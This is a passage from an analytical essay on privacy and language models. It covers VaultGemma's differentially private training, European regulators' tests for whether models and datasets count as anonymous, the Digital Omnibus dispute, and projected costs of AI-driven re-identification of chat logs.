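A developer can also apply differential privacy to the training itself. In ordinary training, software takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Differentially private training also shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no single example can have a large effect, and then adds random noise to the total. The noise does not grow with the batch, so it obscures less of the useful signal in a larger batch. For VaultGemma, Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and repeated the process 100,000 times.

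In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) called it the largest open model fully pretrained with differential privacy. The model has one billion weights. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words.

The guarantee is strong for a detail that is hard to guess. Suppose the secretary's ten-digit number appears in only one sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would produce it once in ten billion attempts. The guarantee limits VaultGemma's chance of producing it to e² × 10^−10 + 1.1 × 10^−10 per attempt, which is less than one in a billion. The guarantee is much weaker for a yes-or-no question. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that she has epilepsy, and one sequence mentions it, the model's answers could in the worst case raise that estimate to about 45%.

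The guarantee also weakens when documents are repeated. Google included some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the total ε could reach 14, which in the worst case could raise a one-in-a-million suspicion to about 55%. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain, and that protecting each user would be better where the developer knows which data belongs to which user. Web pages seldom come with that information, so the guarantee gives little protection to a person discussed on a hundred pages.

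Google also tested VaultGemma with about a million 50-token prompts from its training data and detected no memorisation. That result alone is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in a million. The training data contain about 130 billion passages long enough to hold a prompt and its continuation, so the test could have missed hundreds of thousands of memorised passages. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the model than this test.

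The loss of accuracy was large. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test, with scores in % | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

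Google's researchers say that private training now produces models comparable to ordinary ones from about five years earlier, and that further research can narrow the gap.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found, more troublingly, that VaultGemma made up false statements instead of just leaving out what it had failed to learn. They asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and checked the factual claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2, which is older than all the articles. When the subject is a person, a developer may therefore reduce one privacy problem and worsen another.

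Part of the loss occurs because the method treats rare public facts the same as rare private ones. In a small experiment with invented facts, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 at several levels of privacy. At ε = 30, it learned a fact only if the fact appeared 60 times in each pass through the data. At ε = 13 or less, it learned none even then. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 because its dataset and batches were vastly larger, so these thresholds do not carry over directly.

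Larger models pretrained with differential privacy have been slow to appear. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion weights, but the paper's example of full pretraining is still VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also uses VaultGemma to study private pretraining.

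A buyer also needs to know which round of training the guarantee covers. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patients' notes in the ordinary way, Google's guarantee does not cover the patients. If the hospital instead fine-tunes an ordinary model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the patients but not the people in the original training data. Google's report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

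### When a model may count as anonymous in Europe

In a footnote to its report, Google also says that a model memorises attributes of its training data and can sometimes generate the data from them. The company says it does not mean that the model "contains" a copy of the data. If regulators accepted on that basis that a model holds no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to the model itself.

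The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different view after the Irish regulator asked for its advice. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the board wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters (its weights). The information's mathematical form does not matter if somebody can extract it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB concluded that regulators cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must judge each case separately.

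A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average likelihood is not enough. If the data mentioned 100 million people and the model revealed details about one in 100,000 of them, it would expose 1,000 people. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

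Regulators should also consider who can access the model. They may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. The board's list of possible evidence covers all three claims that developers make.

| Developer's claim | Evidence a regulator may examine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| We scrubbed the training data | Choice of sources, filters, reasons for not using pseudonymised data | Details that the filters missed |
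| The model holds no personal data | Training methods such as differential privacy, the ratio of training data to parameters, tests with direct access | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| The model reveals none | Output filters, attempts to extract data through queries | What someone with the weights could do |

The developer should keep records of its risk assessments, the measures it took for each source of data, who tested the model and how, and the results. The EDPB accepts that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the records do not show that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can find that it has broken the GDPR's accountability rules. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises developers to set up a procedure for assessing a model's anonymity and the risk of identification.

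A capable general-purpose model seems unlikely to meet both conditions. Most such models can give the birth date of a head of government, which is personal data about someone in the training data. VaultGemma would have the same problem with anyone described on many pages. The test seems more realistic for narrow models, such as one that sorts X-ray images and outputs only a diagnosis.

### If the training was unlawful

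A developer that broke the law when training a model has an additional reason to claim the model is anonymous. National regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase some or all of the dataset. They can also order it to erase the model if that is proportionate. The consequences for later uses of the model depend on whether it still holds personal data.

If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data and its developer runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data, and the earlier breach counts against them. If another company runs the model, regulators should ask whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court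 or regulator had already found a breach.

If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. Regulators can still punish the training itself. The rule is logical, because a model without personal data cannot keep harming people's privacy by revealing it. But developers gain so much from a successful claim of anonymity that much depends on how strictly regulators check the evidence. The EDPB says that asserting anonymity is not enough.

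### The scraping guidelines and the response to them

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover the collection of training data by web scraping, which means using software to copy large amounts of text and images from websites. The board adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July and took comments until 30 October.

The draft applies the GDPR to scraping whenever the material includes personal data. Developers may train on very large datasets, but they should decide in advance what they need, consider using synthetic data instead, and leave out sites where scraping is prohibited or that mainly serve children. During and after collection, they should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible. The board also recommends removing duplicates to limit memorisation.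 These steps help a developer justify using personal data, but they do not exempt the dataset from the GDPR. This is close to PCAST's mildest wording, which describes de-identification as an added safeguard.

Besides memorisation, the EDPB warns that a model could infer new facts about people from data about them and others, and that people may censor themselves online if a model with web search could reveal who they are.

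The GDPR generally forbids companies to process data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other subjects without a special exception. A developer that scrapes the web will collect some of this data anyway. The board suggests that a 2019 court ruling on search engines may help the developer if it collects the data incidentally and its activity is similar enough to a search engine's. The developer would have to filter out sensitive data beforehand, delete any it later finds, test whether data can be extracted from the trained model, and monitor and filter the model's answers.

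Lawyers who advise companies had mixed reactions to the draft. Wouter Seinen of Pinsent Masons said it gives more certainty both to platforms that want to innovate and to those that want to stop others from training on their users' content. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* advises that filters, opt-out tools and measures against memorisation make a developer significantly more likely to pass the balancing test for legitimate interest. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* finds the steps practical but the standard still high.

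Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that the board did not always adjust its requirements to match. The criticism is strongest for sensitive data, which the board asks developers to delete from their datasets as soon as they identify it. That may be long after training, when the model may already have memorised the data, and the board's immediate remedy is a stronger output filter. If the developer has already published the weights, the filter protects people only when someone looks for their details through the developer's own chatbot.

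## How European law treats anonymity that weakens over time

The EDPB's advice on scraping concerns personal data, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. PCAST had advised against basing policy on such a boundary. The EU kept the boundary but, unlike HIPAA's Safe Harbor, did not tie it to a fixed list of identifiers. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and its likely development. An unchanged file can therefore be anonymous one year and personal the next.

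### The three criteria of 2014

In April 2014, a month before PCAST reported, the Article 29 Working Party published its Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques. The Working Party brought together the EU's national privacy regulators until the EDPB replaced it in 2018. It gave custodians three questions to ask about a dataset:

- Can someone still single out a person by isolating the records about them?
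- Can someone link records about the same person, within the dataset or across two datasets?
- Can someone infer a fact about a person, with significant probability, from the other values?

If the answer to all three questions was no, the data were anonymous. Otherwise, the custodian had to examine the risk in more detail. AOL's search file would have failed on all three, because each user's number linked her searches together, reporters could match them to a real person, and the searches revealed a good deal about her.

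The Working Party reviewed the common techniques and found none certain to meet all three criteria. K-anonymity, for example, prevents singling out but not inference. So the regulators agreed with much of PCAST's assessment. They still thought a careful combination of techniques could take data outside the law, but they told custodians to reassess the risk regularly because researchers keep finding new attacks.

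The opinion was very strict in two ways. The Working Party considered individual-level records to be personal data for everybody as long as anyone kept the originals, even if the recipient could never see those originals. Its question about inference, read literally, would also cover almost any useful research. For example, a study of smokers lets an insurer infer something about a smoker who never took part.

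### Comments from the shareholders of a failed bank

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Working Party's position on originals in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it took over the resolution of Spain's Banco Popular, which wiped out the investments of the shareholders and some of the creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether they deserved compensation. They registered with proof of identity and submitted their comments through an online form. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a random code that only the SRB could match to the name.

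Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, agreed. The SRB argued that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, so it had not shared personal data. A lower court ruled for the SRB in 2023, and the Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025.

The Court held that coded data remain personal for the organisation with the key, but not for a recipient that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the people who wrote them. The SRB still lost on the complaint itself. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that applies the ruling, the duty to tell people about recipients arises when an organisation collects their data. At that point the SRB knew who everybody was, so it had to tell them about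 Deloitte even if Deloitte could not identify them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that plans to share coded chats has to tell its users who will receive them.

This brings EU law closer to Rubinstein and Hartzog, who also wanted the rules to depend on who receives the data. It could have created a loophole for companies that send their data through a firm that cannot identify anyone, but two rules limit this. First, a contractor that works on a company's instructions has to treat the data as personal if they are personal for the company. The second rule applies when a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data on and it cannot be ruled out that the next holder could identify people. For that transfer, the EDPB considers the data personal for the next holder and, indirectly, for the recipient.

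### An insignificant likelihood, and for whom

The EDPB adopted the draft guidelines on 7 July 2026, and Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that they will replace the 2014 opinion once they are final. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the board could still change anything described below.

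Under the draft, the likelihood of identification must be "insignificant in reality" but need not be zero. The EDPB puts no number on this, just as HHS puts none on "very small". Following the Court, the EDPB accepts three reasons for leaving a method of identification out of the assessment: the method is impossible to carry out, it would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or the law prohibits it.

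The board heavily qualifies the last of these. It assumes people generally obey the law, but evidence can rebut that assumption, for instance if nobody enforces the ban or people have broken it in similar situations. In one of its examples, a media company shares data with a local authority and keeps the information needed to identify people on its own poorly secured servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, which respects the law, but not for foreign hackers who might intercept them, because the same hackers could probably break into the company's servers too. The company decides to upgrade its security and then test again.

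A contractual ban on re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, since the parties can revise or ignore it. It can only supplement technical measures, and it should be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. By contrast, the FTC's three-part test in the United States makes such a ban one of the conditions for treating data as de-identified.

The board also warns custodians against relying on a holder's lack of motive. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify someone by accident or because an outside authority forces them to. But the custodian should still consider how valuable an identification would be to the holder, compared with the cost and the risk of getting caught. This is close to asking about motive, except that the custodian can document value, such as what a health record is worth to an insurer, instead of relying on an opinion about what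 a partner would want.

The draft lists many people and organisations whose ability to identify someone might matter, depending on who could get the data: rogue employees, neighbours and colleagues, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. In an earlier case about a European Commission press release, the Court considered whether an investigative journalist could identify the person, because press releases are meant for journalists, some of whom are better than the average reader at identifying people.

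A custodian can assess whether data are anonymous in two ways. In the contextual approach, the custodian examines what each relevant holder could do. This follows the legal standard exactly, but a custodian who overlooks somebody's abilities will wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. In the simplified approach, the custodian ignores the differences between holders and checks whether identification is possible at all with existing resources. This errs towards treating anonymous data as personal. A custodian can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one only after finding a possible attack. A complainant cannot use the simplified approach to prove that a company broke the law, because it may be stricter than the law.

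### The criteria as revised

The EDPB has kept the three criteria from 2014 and rewritten them.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values in the data is unique to one person | The only person in a table with a given job, age and town |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | A patient's birth year, sex and postcode area also appear in a dataset with names |
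| No Inference | Nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data | Phone locations that show where one user sleeps and works |

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, though data that fail one may still be found anonymous after further analysis. HHS's example of the 25-year-old man, who is unique in the dataset but one of five in his region, would probably be such a case.

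Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who make up one team, earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. If only some managers can see the internal report, the published total reveals that salary only to them.

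An inference is "meaningful", and so counts against a dataset, only if it relies on the person's own data and could affect her rights and interests. This excludes inferences from general knowledge or population-wide patterns, such as the one about the smokers. To check where an inference comes from, the EDPB suggests running the anonymisation once with the person's records and once without them. If the inference works equally well both times, it did not come from her records. Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, but the EDPB sets no equivalent of ε, so it leaves open how large a difference would matter.

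The board also requires an attack to be accurate enough to act on. If someone infers the salaries of everyone in a large organisation, but only one inference is reliable and he cannot tell which, the board does not count the attack as successful. This exception became less useful to custodians once language models could identify which of their answers were correct, as some did in Wen and Li's tests.

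The whole dataset counts as personal if even one person in it remains identifiable, unless the custodian handles its parts separately. This is far stricter than a test based on the average rates that defenders of de-identification usually quote, though the board does not explain how it fits with allowing a likelihood of identification above zero. Suppose each of 40,000 people in a dataset faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of identification, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker identifies at least one of them is 1 − 0.99999^40,000, or about 33%. The custodian could call each person's risk insignificant, and a regulator could answer that about one in three such datasets would expose somebody.

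### When anonymous data become personal again

In paragraph 35 of the draft, the EDPB accepts PCAST's premise. It says the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time as technology and techniques improve and additional information becomes available. If the likelihood is no longer insignificant, data that were anonymous should "again be considered personal". The controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process the data, is then accountable for any processing. The board calls it good practice for anyone who processes anonymised data to reassess the likelihood periodically, wherever possible and as appropriate.

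A custodian in Europe cannot gain a permanent exemption by anonymising data, which removes the defect PCAST saw in laws like FERPA. If the data become identifiable again, the duties return without a new statute or a regulator's decision. But nobody may notice the change. Reassessment is good practice, not an obligation in itself, and a holder who never reassesses may treat personal data as anonymous for years. On liability, the EDPB refers to *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), in which the Court held that regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. Whether a holder is fined will therefore depend largely on whether regulators and courts consider a failure to reassess negligent. I expect them to do so for a large AI company, which can hardly claim not to know what language models can do, but much less readily for a small charity.

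The draft also has an odd gap for older data. In a footnote, the board says it does not expect controllers to reassess datasets they found to be anonymous under the 2014 opinion, though it again recommends periodic assessments. This spares controllers a lot of paperwork when the guidelines change. But language models have made interviews and forum posts easier to attack since 2016, and paragraph 35 applies to a dataset assessed as anonymous that year whether or not anyone reassesses it.

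The EDPB says most documented re-identification techniques already need few resources and run on ordinary computers within a reasonable time. It expects AI, "especially agentic AI", to reduce the time and cost further. AI may also make it quicker to gather facts scattered across public sources, which the board says could significantly increase the means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

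This matters most when a custodian argues that identifying people would take disproportionate effort. Cheaper labour makes little difference to a table of a few coarse facts, but the argument that nobody would spend a week reading one user's messages is much weaker once an agent can read them for a few dollars. Under the draft's contextual approach, custodians should build in safety margins and consider reasonably foreseeable technology as well as what exists today, but the draft does not specify how many years ahead to look or how wide the margins should be.

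A leak can end anonymity suddenly. If a custodian's assessment assumed that some other file would stay secret, and a thief publishes that file, the custodian has to redo the assessment and may have to report a personal data breach. The board also wants custodians to keep records of their anonymisation and testing after the work is finished. Without those records, nobody could tell later which assumption had failed.

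The board advises controllers not to describe data as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable, which would affect several AI companies. In the United States, "de-identified" is a statutory term that a company can satisfy partly through contracts and public promises. A provider that uses the American term in a privacy notice for European users may therefore mislead readers in France with a claim that is true in California. Anthropic's promise to keep some chats in "de-identified" form for up to five years would need checking against this advice, because those chats are probably only pseudonymised at first.

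### One set of chat logs in three sets of hands

Suppose a European chatbot provider has two years of chats from 40,000 users. It deletes names and contact details, replaces each account name with a code, and keeps the original chats. One of the users is the chemistry teacher with the ferry commute and the church organ. The provider wants to study the edited chats itself, share them with a university linguist and perhaps publish them.

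The test is easy to apply to the provider, which can search its original chats for any sentence in the edited file and find the account. The edited chats are therefore personal data in its hands, and the GDPR applies to everything it does with them, including the editing. Deleting the originals would remove the easiest way to identify the teacher, but the edited chats would still mention the ferry and the organ, which the provider's staff could look up like anyone else.

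The linguist needs more steps.

1. **Whose perspective applies?** If she analyses the chats on the provider's instructions, the provider's perspective does, and the data are personal for her too. Suppose instead that she chooses her own questions and methods, so the assessment considers what she could do.
2. **No Record Isolation.** The draft defines a record as everything in the data that its holder knows to relate to the same person. Because of the codes, that means all of a user's messages over two years. Practically every user's record is unique, so the file fails.
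3. **No Linkage.** A school's staff page and a parish newsletter could both match the teacher's record. The file fails again.
4. **No Inference.** Anyone who has made that match learns about her illness and her job application. The conclusions are about one person, they could affect her, and they would disappear if the provider took her chats out of the file. It fails a third time.
5. **Is the linguist reasonably likely to have the means?** Identification is clearly possible. An AI agent makes it cheap, so the effort is not disproportionate. Her contract forbids it, but a contract is not a legal prohibition, and the provider should not rely on her having no interest in the teacher.

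The chats are probably personal data for the linguist as well. Using a secure facility would not change this if she could read whole conversations there, since she could remember the ferry and the organ and search for them at home. It would change if the facility only let her run programs on the chats and take away checked totals. A specific law against re-identification would also help the provider's case. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites, as an example, the existing ban for people who use data under the European Health Data Space, but that ban would not cover an ordinary chatbot's logs.

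Publication is the easiest case to decide after the provider's own. If the file were published, the relevant holders would include the teacher's colleagues, who could recognise her without AI, as well as journalists and criminals. The file would be personal data, and publishing it would need a legal basis under the GDPR.

The results differ for other versions of the same chats:

| What the provider releases | In the provider's hands | In the linguist's hands | Published |
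|---|---|---|---|
| Edited chats, with each user's messages together | Personal | Probably personal | Personal |
| Separate messages without codes, after removing any that clearly point to someone | Personal, because it can match them to the originals | Possibly anonymous, if she works in a secure facility | Probably personal, because some revealing messages will slip through |
| Noisy counts of topics that at least 500 users raised | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous | Probably anonymous |

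The linguist's position is also the most likely to change over time. Suppose she had received the edited chats in 2023, and an expert had advised that tracing a writer from such clues would take a skilled investigator several days per person. The university might reasonably have judged that effort disproportionate and stored the file as anonymous. By 2026 an AI agent could make the attempt for a few dollars, as Lermen and colleagues showed with forum users. Under paragraph 35 the university would now hold personal data. It would need a legal basis for keeping the data and would have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, from security to users' rights. If it had shared copies with twenty other universities on the assumption that the file was anonymous, they would all have the same obligations, and the draft does not require anyone to warn them.

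### The dispute over the definition

The EU's legal definition of personal data has been in dispute since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data and privacy. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else could. The Commission also wanted the power to set technical criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for some holders.

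Much of this resembles *EDPS v SRB*, and the Commission presented it as a clarification. The clearest difference concerns data that may be passed on. Under the Commission's wording, data would not become personal for a holder merely because a potential later recipient could identify people. If the linguist's university were likely to pass the chats to a data broker who could identify people, the GDPR would bind the broker but not the university. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took the opposite view in the June draft of its position. It said that data that are impersonal in themselves can become personal, for both the sender and the recipient, when they are passed to someone who can identify people.

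The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the Commission's proposal in a joint opinion in February 2026. They argued that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also argued that the Commission should not decide alone when pseudonymised data stop being personal, since that determines the scope of the whole law. The member states removed both changes from their first compromise text the same month, and Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* treated this as the end of the Commission's attempt to reopen the GDPR.

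In a joint letter, the D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven member states including Ireland, Spain and Poland, warned that dropping the new definition could undermine some of the package's most important simplifications. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council is giving more power to the same regulators whose "maximalist readings" made the reform necessary. This complaint has some merit, because the Council's June draft would require the EDPB to issue an opinion, after consulting the public, on how to pseudonymise and anonymise data effectively. Its view of what counts as anonymous would then carry even more weight than it does now.

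The newsletter digidata makes a better argument for the companies' side in *Context Is Not a Loophole*, which defends the Court's ruling against privacy campaigners. It argues that if lawful anonymisation for a particular recipient becomes too unattractive, custodians will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements, with no benefit to the people in the data. El Emam and colleagues had made much the same point about American hospitals. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata welcomes the EDPB's acceptance of context but finds the draft guidelines too burdensome to simplify anything. The five steps for one linguist partly support that complaint, and a small company without a statistician would struggle with them. But the company would still have had to do most of the work under the Commission's definition, because it would have had to find out what means of identification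 it was reasonably likely to use.

Campaigners saw the package as an attack on the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) cites a warning from more than 130 civil society organisations and unions that the package was the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of the new definition and of the Commission's proposed powers, but it warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that other dangerous parts remained. Campaigners had good reason to worry about the rule on later recipients, which would have made it easier to move coded data through a chain of companies. They gained less from keeping the old wording than they may have hoped, because the Court already reads it as allowing the same data to be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

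On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position for negotiations with the European Parliament. It kept the existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position would also let developers use some sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards, and clarify the legal basis for AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticises the result as more AI training and less data protection. These provisions could reduce developers' need to claim that their data is anonymous, by letting them lawfully train on personal data.

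Parliament has not yet settled its position, and the three institutions cannot start negotiating a final text until it does. In first reactions collected by Agence Europe, the centre-right EPP, the largest group, welcomed the package, while the Socialists, the Greens and The Left planned to reject the Commission's proposals and the liberal Renew group was divided. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and related privacy rules, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within the EPP. For now the old definition still applies, as the Court interpreted it in 2025.

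## How long a de-identification claim can be relied on

Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset can stop being anonymous at any time, but its holder has no fixed date for checking. When the holder should check depends on how quickly privacy claims go wrong. PCAST expected them to be harder to keep than claims about computer security. It wrote that security faces tomorrow's threats on today's platforms, whereas privacy "deals with tomorrow's threats against tomorrow's platforms". An engineer who certifies that a machine is secure is promising that its existing protections will stop programs nobody has written yet, but the engineer knows the machine. Somebody who certifies that a file is private also has to allow for outside data and algorithms that do not exist yet.

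A de-identification claim is hardest to rely on over time when outsiders already have the file, because they can run new programs on it and combine it with new data. A company that keeps its logs to itself still decides who can run which programs on them, so it has some control over future attempts to re-identify people. Differentially private releases largely avoid the problem because their guarantee covers future programs and future data.

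### How age changes the risk

Time can also make data safer. In *Practical Approaches to Big Data Privacy Over Time* (2016), Altman, Wood and colleagues studied how researchers protect people in long-running projects such as the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed participants and their descendants since 1948. They split privacy risk into three parts: how easily someone can identify a person in the data, the threats to the data, and how vulnerable the person is to harm. They think these parts multiply, so the total risk would be low if any one of them were close to zero.

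| As this increases | Ease of identification | Threats | Vulnerability to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age: time between collection and analysis | Small decrease | Moderate increase | Moderate decrease |
| Period: how long the same people are followed | Small increase | Moderate increase | No substantial evidence of an effect |
| Frequency: how often they are measured | Large increase | Small increase | No substantial evidence of an effect |

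The entries are judgements based on earlier research, not measurements. Chat logs do badly on both period and frequency because a regular user may add to her record every day for years. If a company tests its file in January and keeps adding messages under the same codes, people in the file will be easier to identify by December. The January result will be out of date even if nobody has invented a better attack.

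The effects of the data's age are more mixed. A man with red hair may be grey thirty years later, so the detail no longer identifies him, and a bad school grade does him less harm at 48 than at 18. The US government relies on this when it opens identifiable census records to the public after 72 years. But longer storage gives thieves more time to steal a file and analysts more time to find new uses for it. Altman and colleagues classed better analytical methods as threats, so their "small decrease" in ease of identification does not include the change that worried PCAST most.

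### What twenty million attempts would cost

As a rough projection, suppose a thief obtained the 20 million ChatGPT conversations from the *New York Times* case. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to name a forum user. At that price, one attempt per conversation would cost $20 million to $80 million. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. If the price of this attack fell as fast, the thief would pay about $1.5 million to $6 million after one year and $100,000 to $500,000 after two.

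This projection is only illustrative, and other estimates of the rate are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates about 2-fold after adjusting posted prices for model quality. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens.

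| Assumed yearly fall in price | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs under $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $1.5–6 million | $0.1–0.5 million | 1.2–1.7 years |
| 5-fold (low end of *The Price of Progress*) | $4–16 million | $0.8–3.2 million | 1.9–2.7 years |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $10–39 million | $5–19 million | 4–6 years |
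| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $20–80 million | $20–80 million | Never |

Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Their approach fits a thief who is satisfied with what agents could do in 2026. A thief who kept switching to models that reason for longer would probably pay something closer to Zhu's price per task.

None of these estimates measured the cost of finding a person. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The price decline they estimate also slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. When Zhu left out benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the estimated yearly change moved by two thirds of the original figure. Nils Lehr, commenting under Roodman and Bye's article,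 adds that AI companies are selling at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall in price.

An attempt also includes web searches, and search fees may not fall as fast as the price of the model. Suppose searches account for 20 cents of a $1 attempt and search fees stay the same. After two years at the 13-fold rate, the other 80 cents would shrink to half a cent, but 20 million attempts would still cost about $4 million, compared with $0.1 million if search fees fell at the same rate.

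Many attempts would fail however little they cost, because a single conversation often contains no clue to who wrote it, whereas Lermen and colleagues worked from a user's posting history. If the writers of only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations could be identified, each correct name would cost the thief $10,000 to $40,000 today, or about $60 to $240 in two years if prices fell 13-fold a year. The thief would also get false names mixed in with the correct ones. Lower prices would let him repeat each attempt to check the names, but this would remove only some of the false ones.

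But the projection may also overstate the cost. The thief could first use a cheap model to filter out conversations about recipes and homework, much as Li used a model to choose which interviews with scientists to attack. If one conversation in 100 looked promising, attacking those would cost $200,000 to $800,000 at today's prices, so he may not need to wait for prices to fall before attacking the most revealing conversations.

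### Stale details, better defences and unlikely targets

Old details become outdated, but a year is not enough to protect people. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' earlier comments to ones they wrote at least a year later. They succeeded for about a third of the users, because people's interests, background and writing style tend to last. A ten-year gap would presumably protect more of them, but the experiment did not test one.

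An attacker can also compare old messages with old web pages. The chemistry teacher may have moved inland and stopped playing the organ, but the parish newsletter that mentions her playing could still be online. Some old records become easier to find, such as the decades-old property and criminal records that Altman and colleagues say are now being digitised. The age of the messages reduces the harm of identification more than its likelihood, though not for every fact. Her secret job application will stop mattering once she gets the job or gives up on it, but she will have coeliac disease for life.

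AURA's results suggest that custodians benefit from the same progress. A better editing tool in 2029 will help with logs that a company still holds, but it cannot improve a copy that somebody downloaded in 2026.

AI providers could instead try to detect and refuse requests to identify people. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because their attack consists of ordinary-looking requests to summarise, search and rank. An attacker can also avoid the providers by running an open model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general measures. If the same is true of re-identification, perfect refusals by every provider would delay an attacker with a home computer by about a year.

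The third reply is that most people are not targets. That is true, and nobody is likely to care who asked a chatbot for a particular recipe. It was more reassuring when an attacker had to choose a victim before spending a week on her. With cheap attempts, he can try everyone and choose his victims from the names that come back. Let C be the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and V what a correct name is worth to him. Trying a random record pays once C is less than pV. If C falls g-fold a year, that happens after

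t = ln(C / pV) / ln g years.

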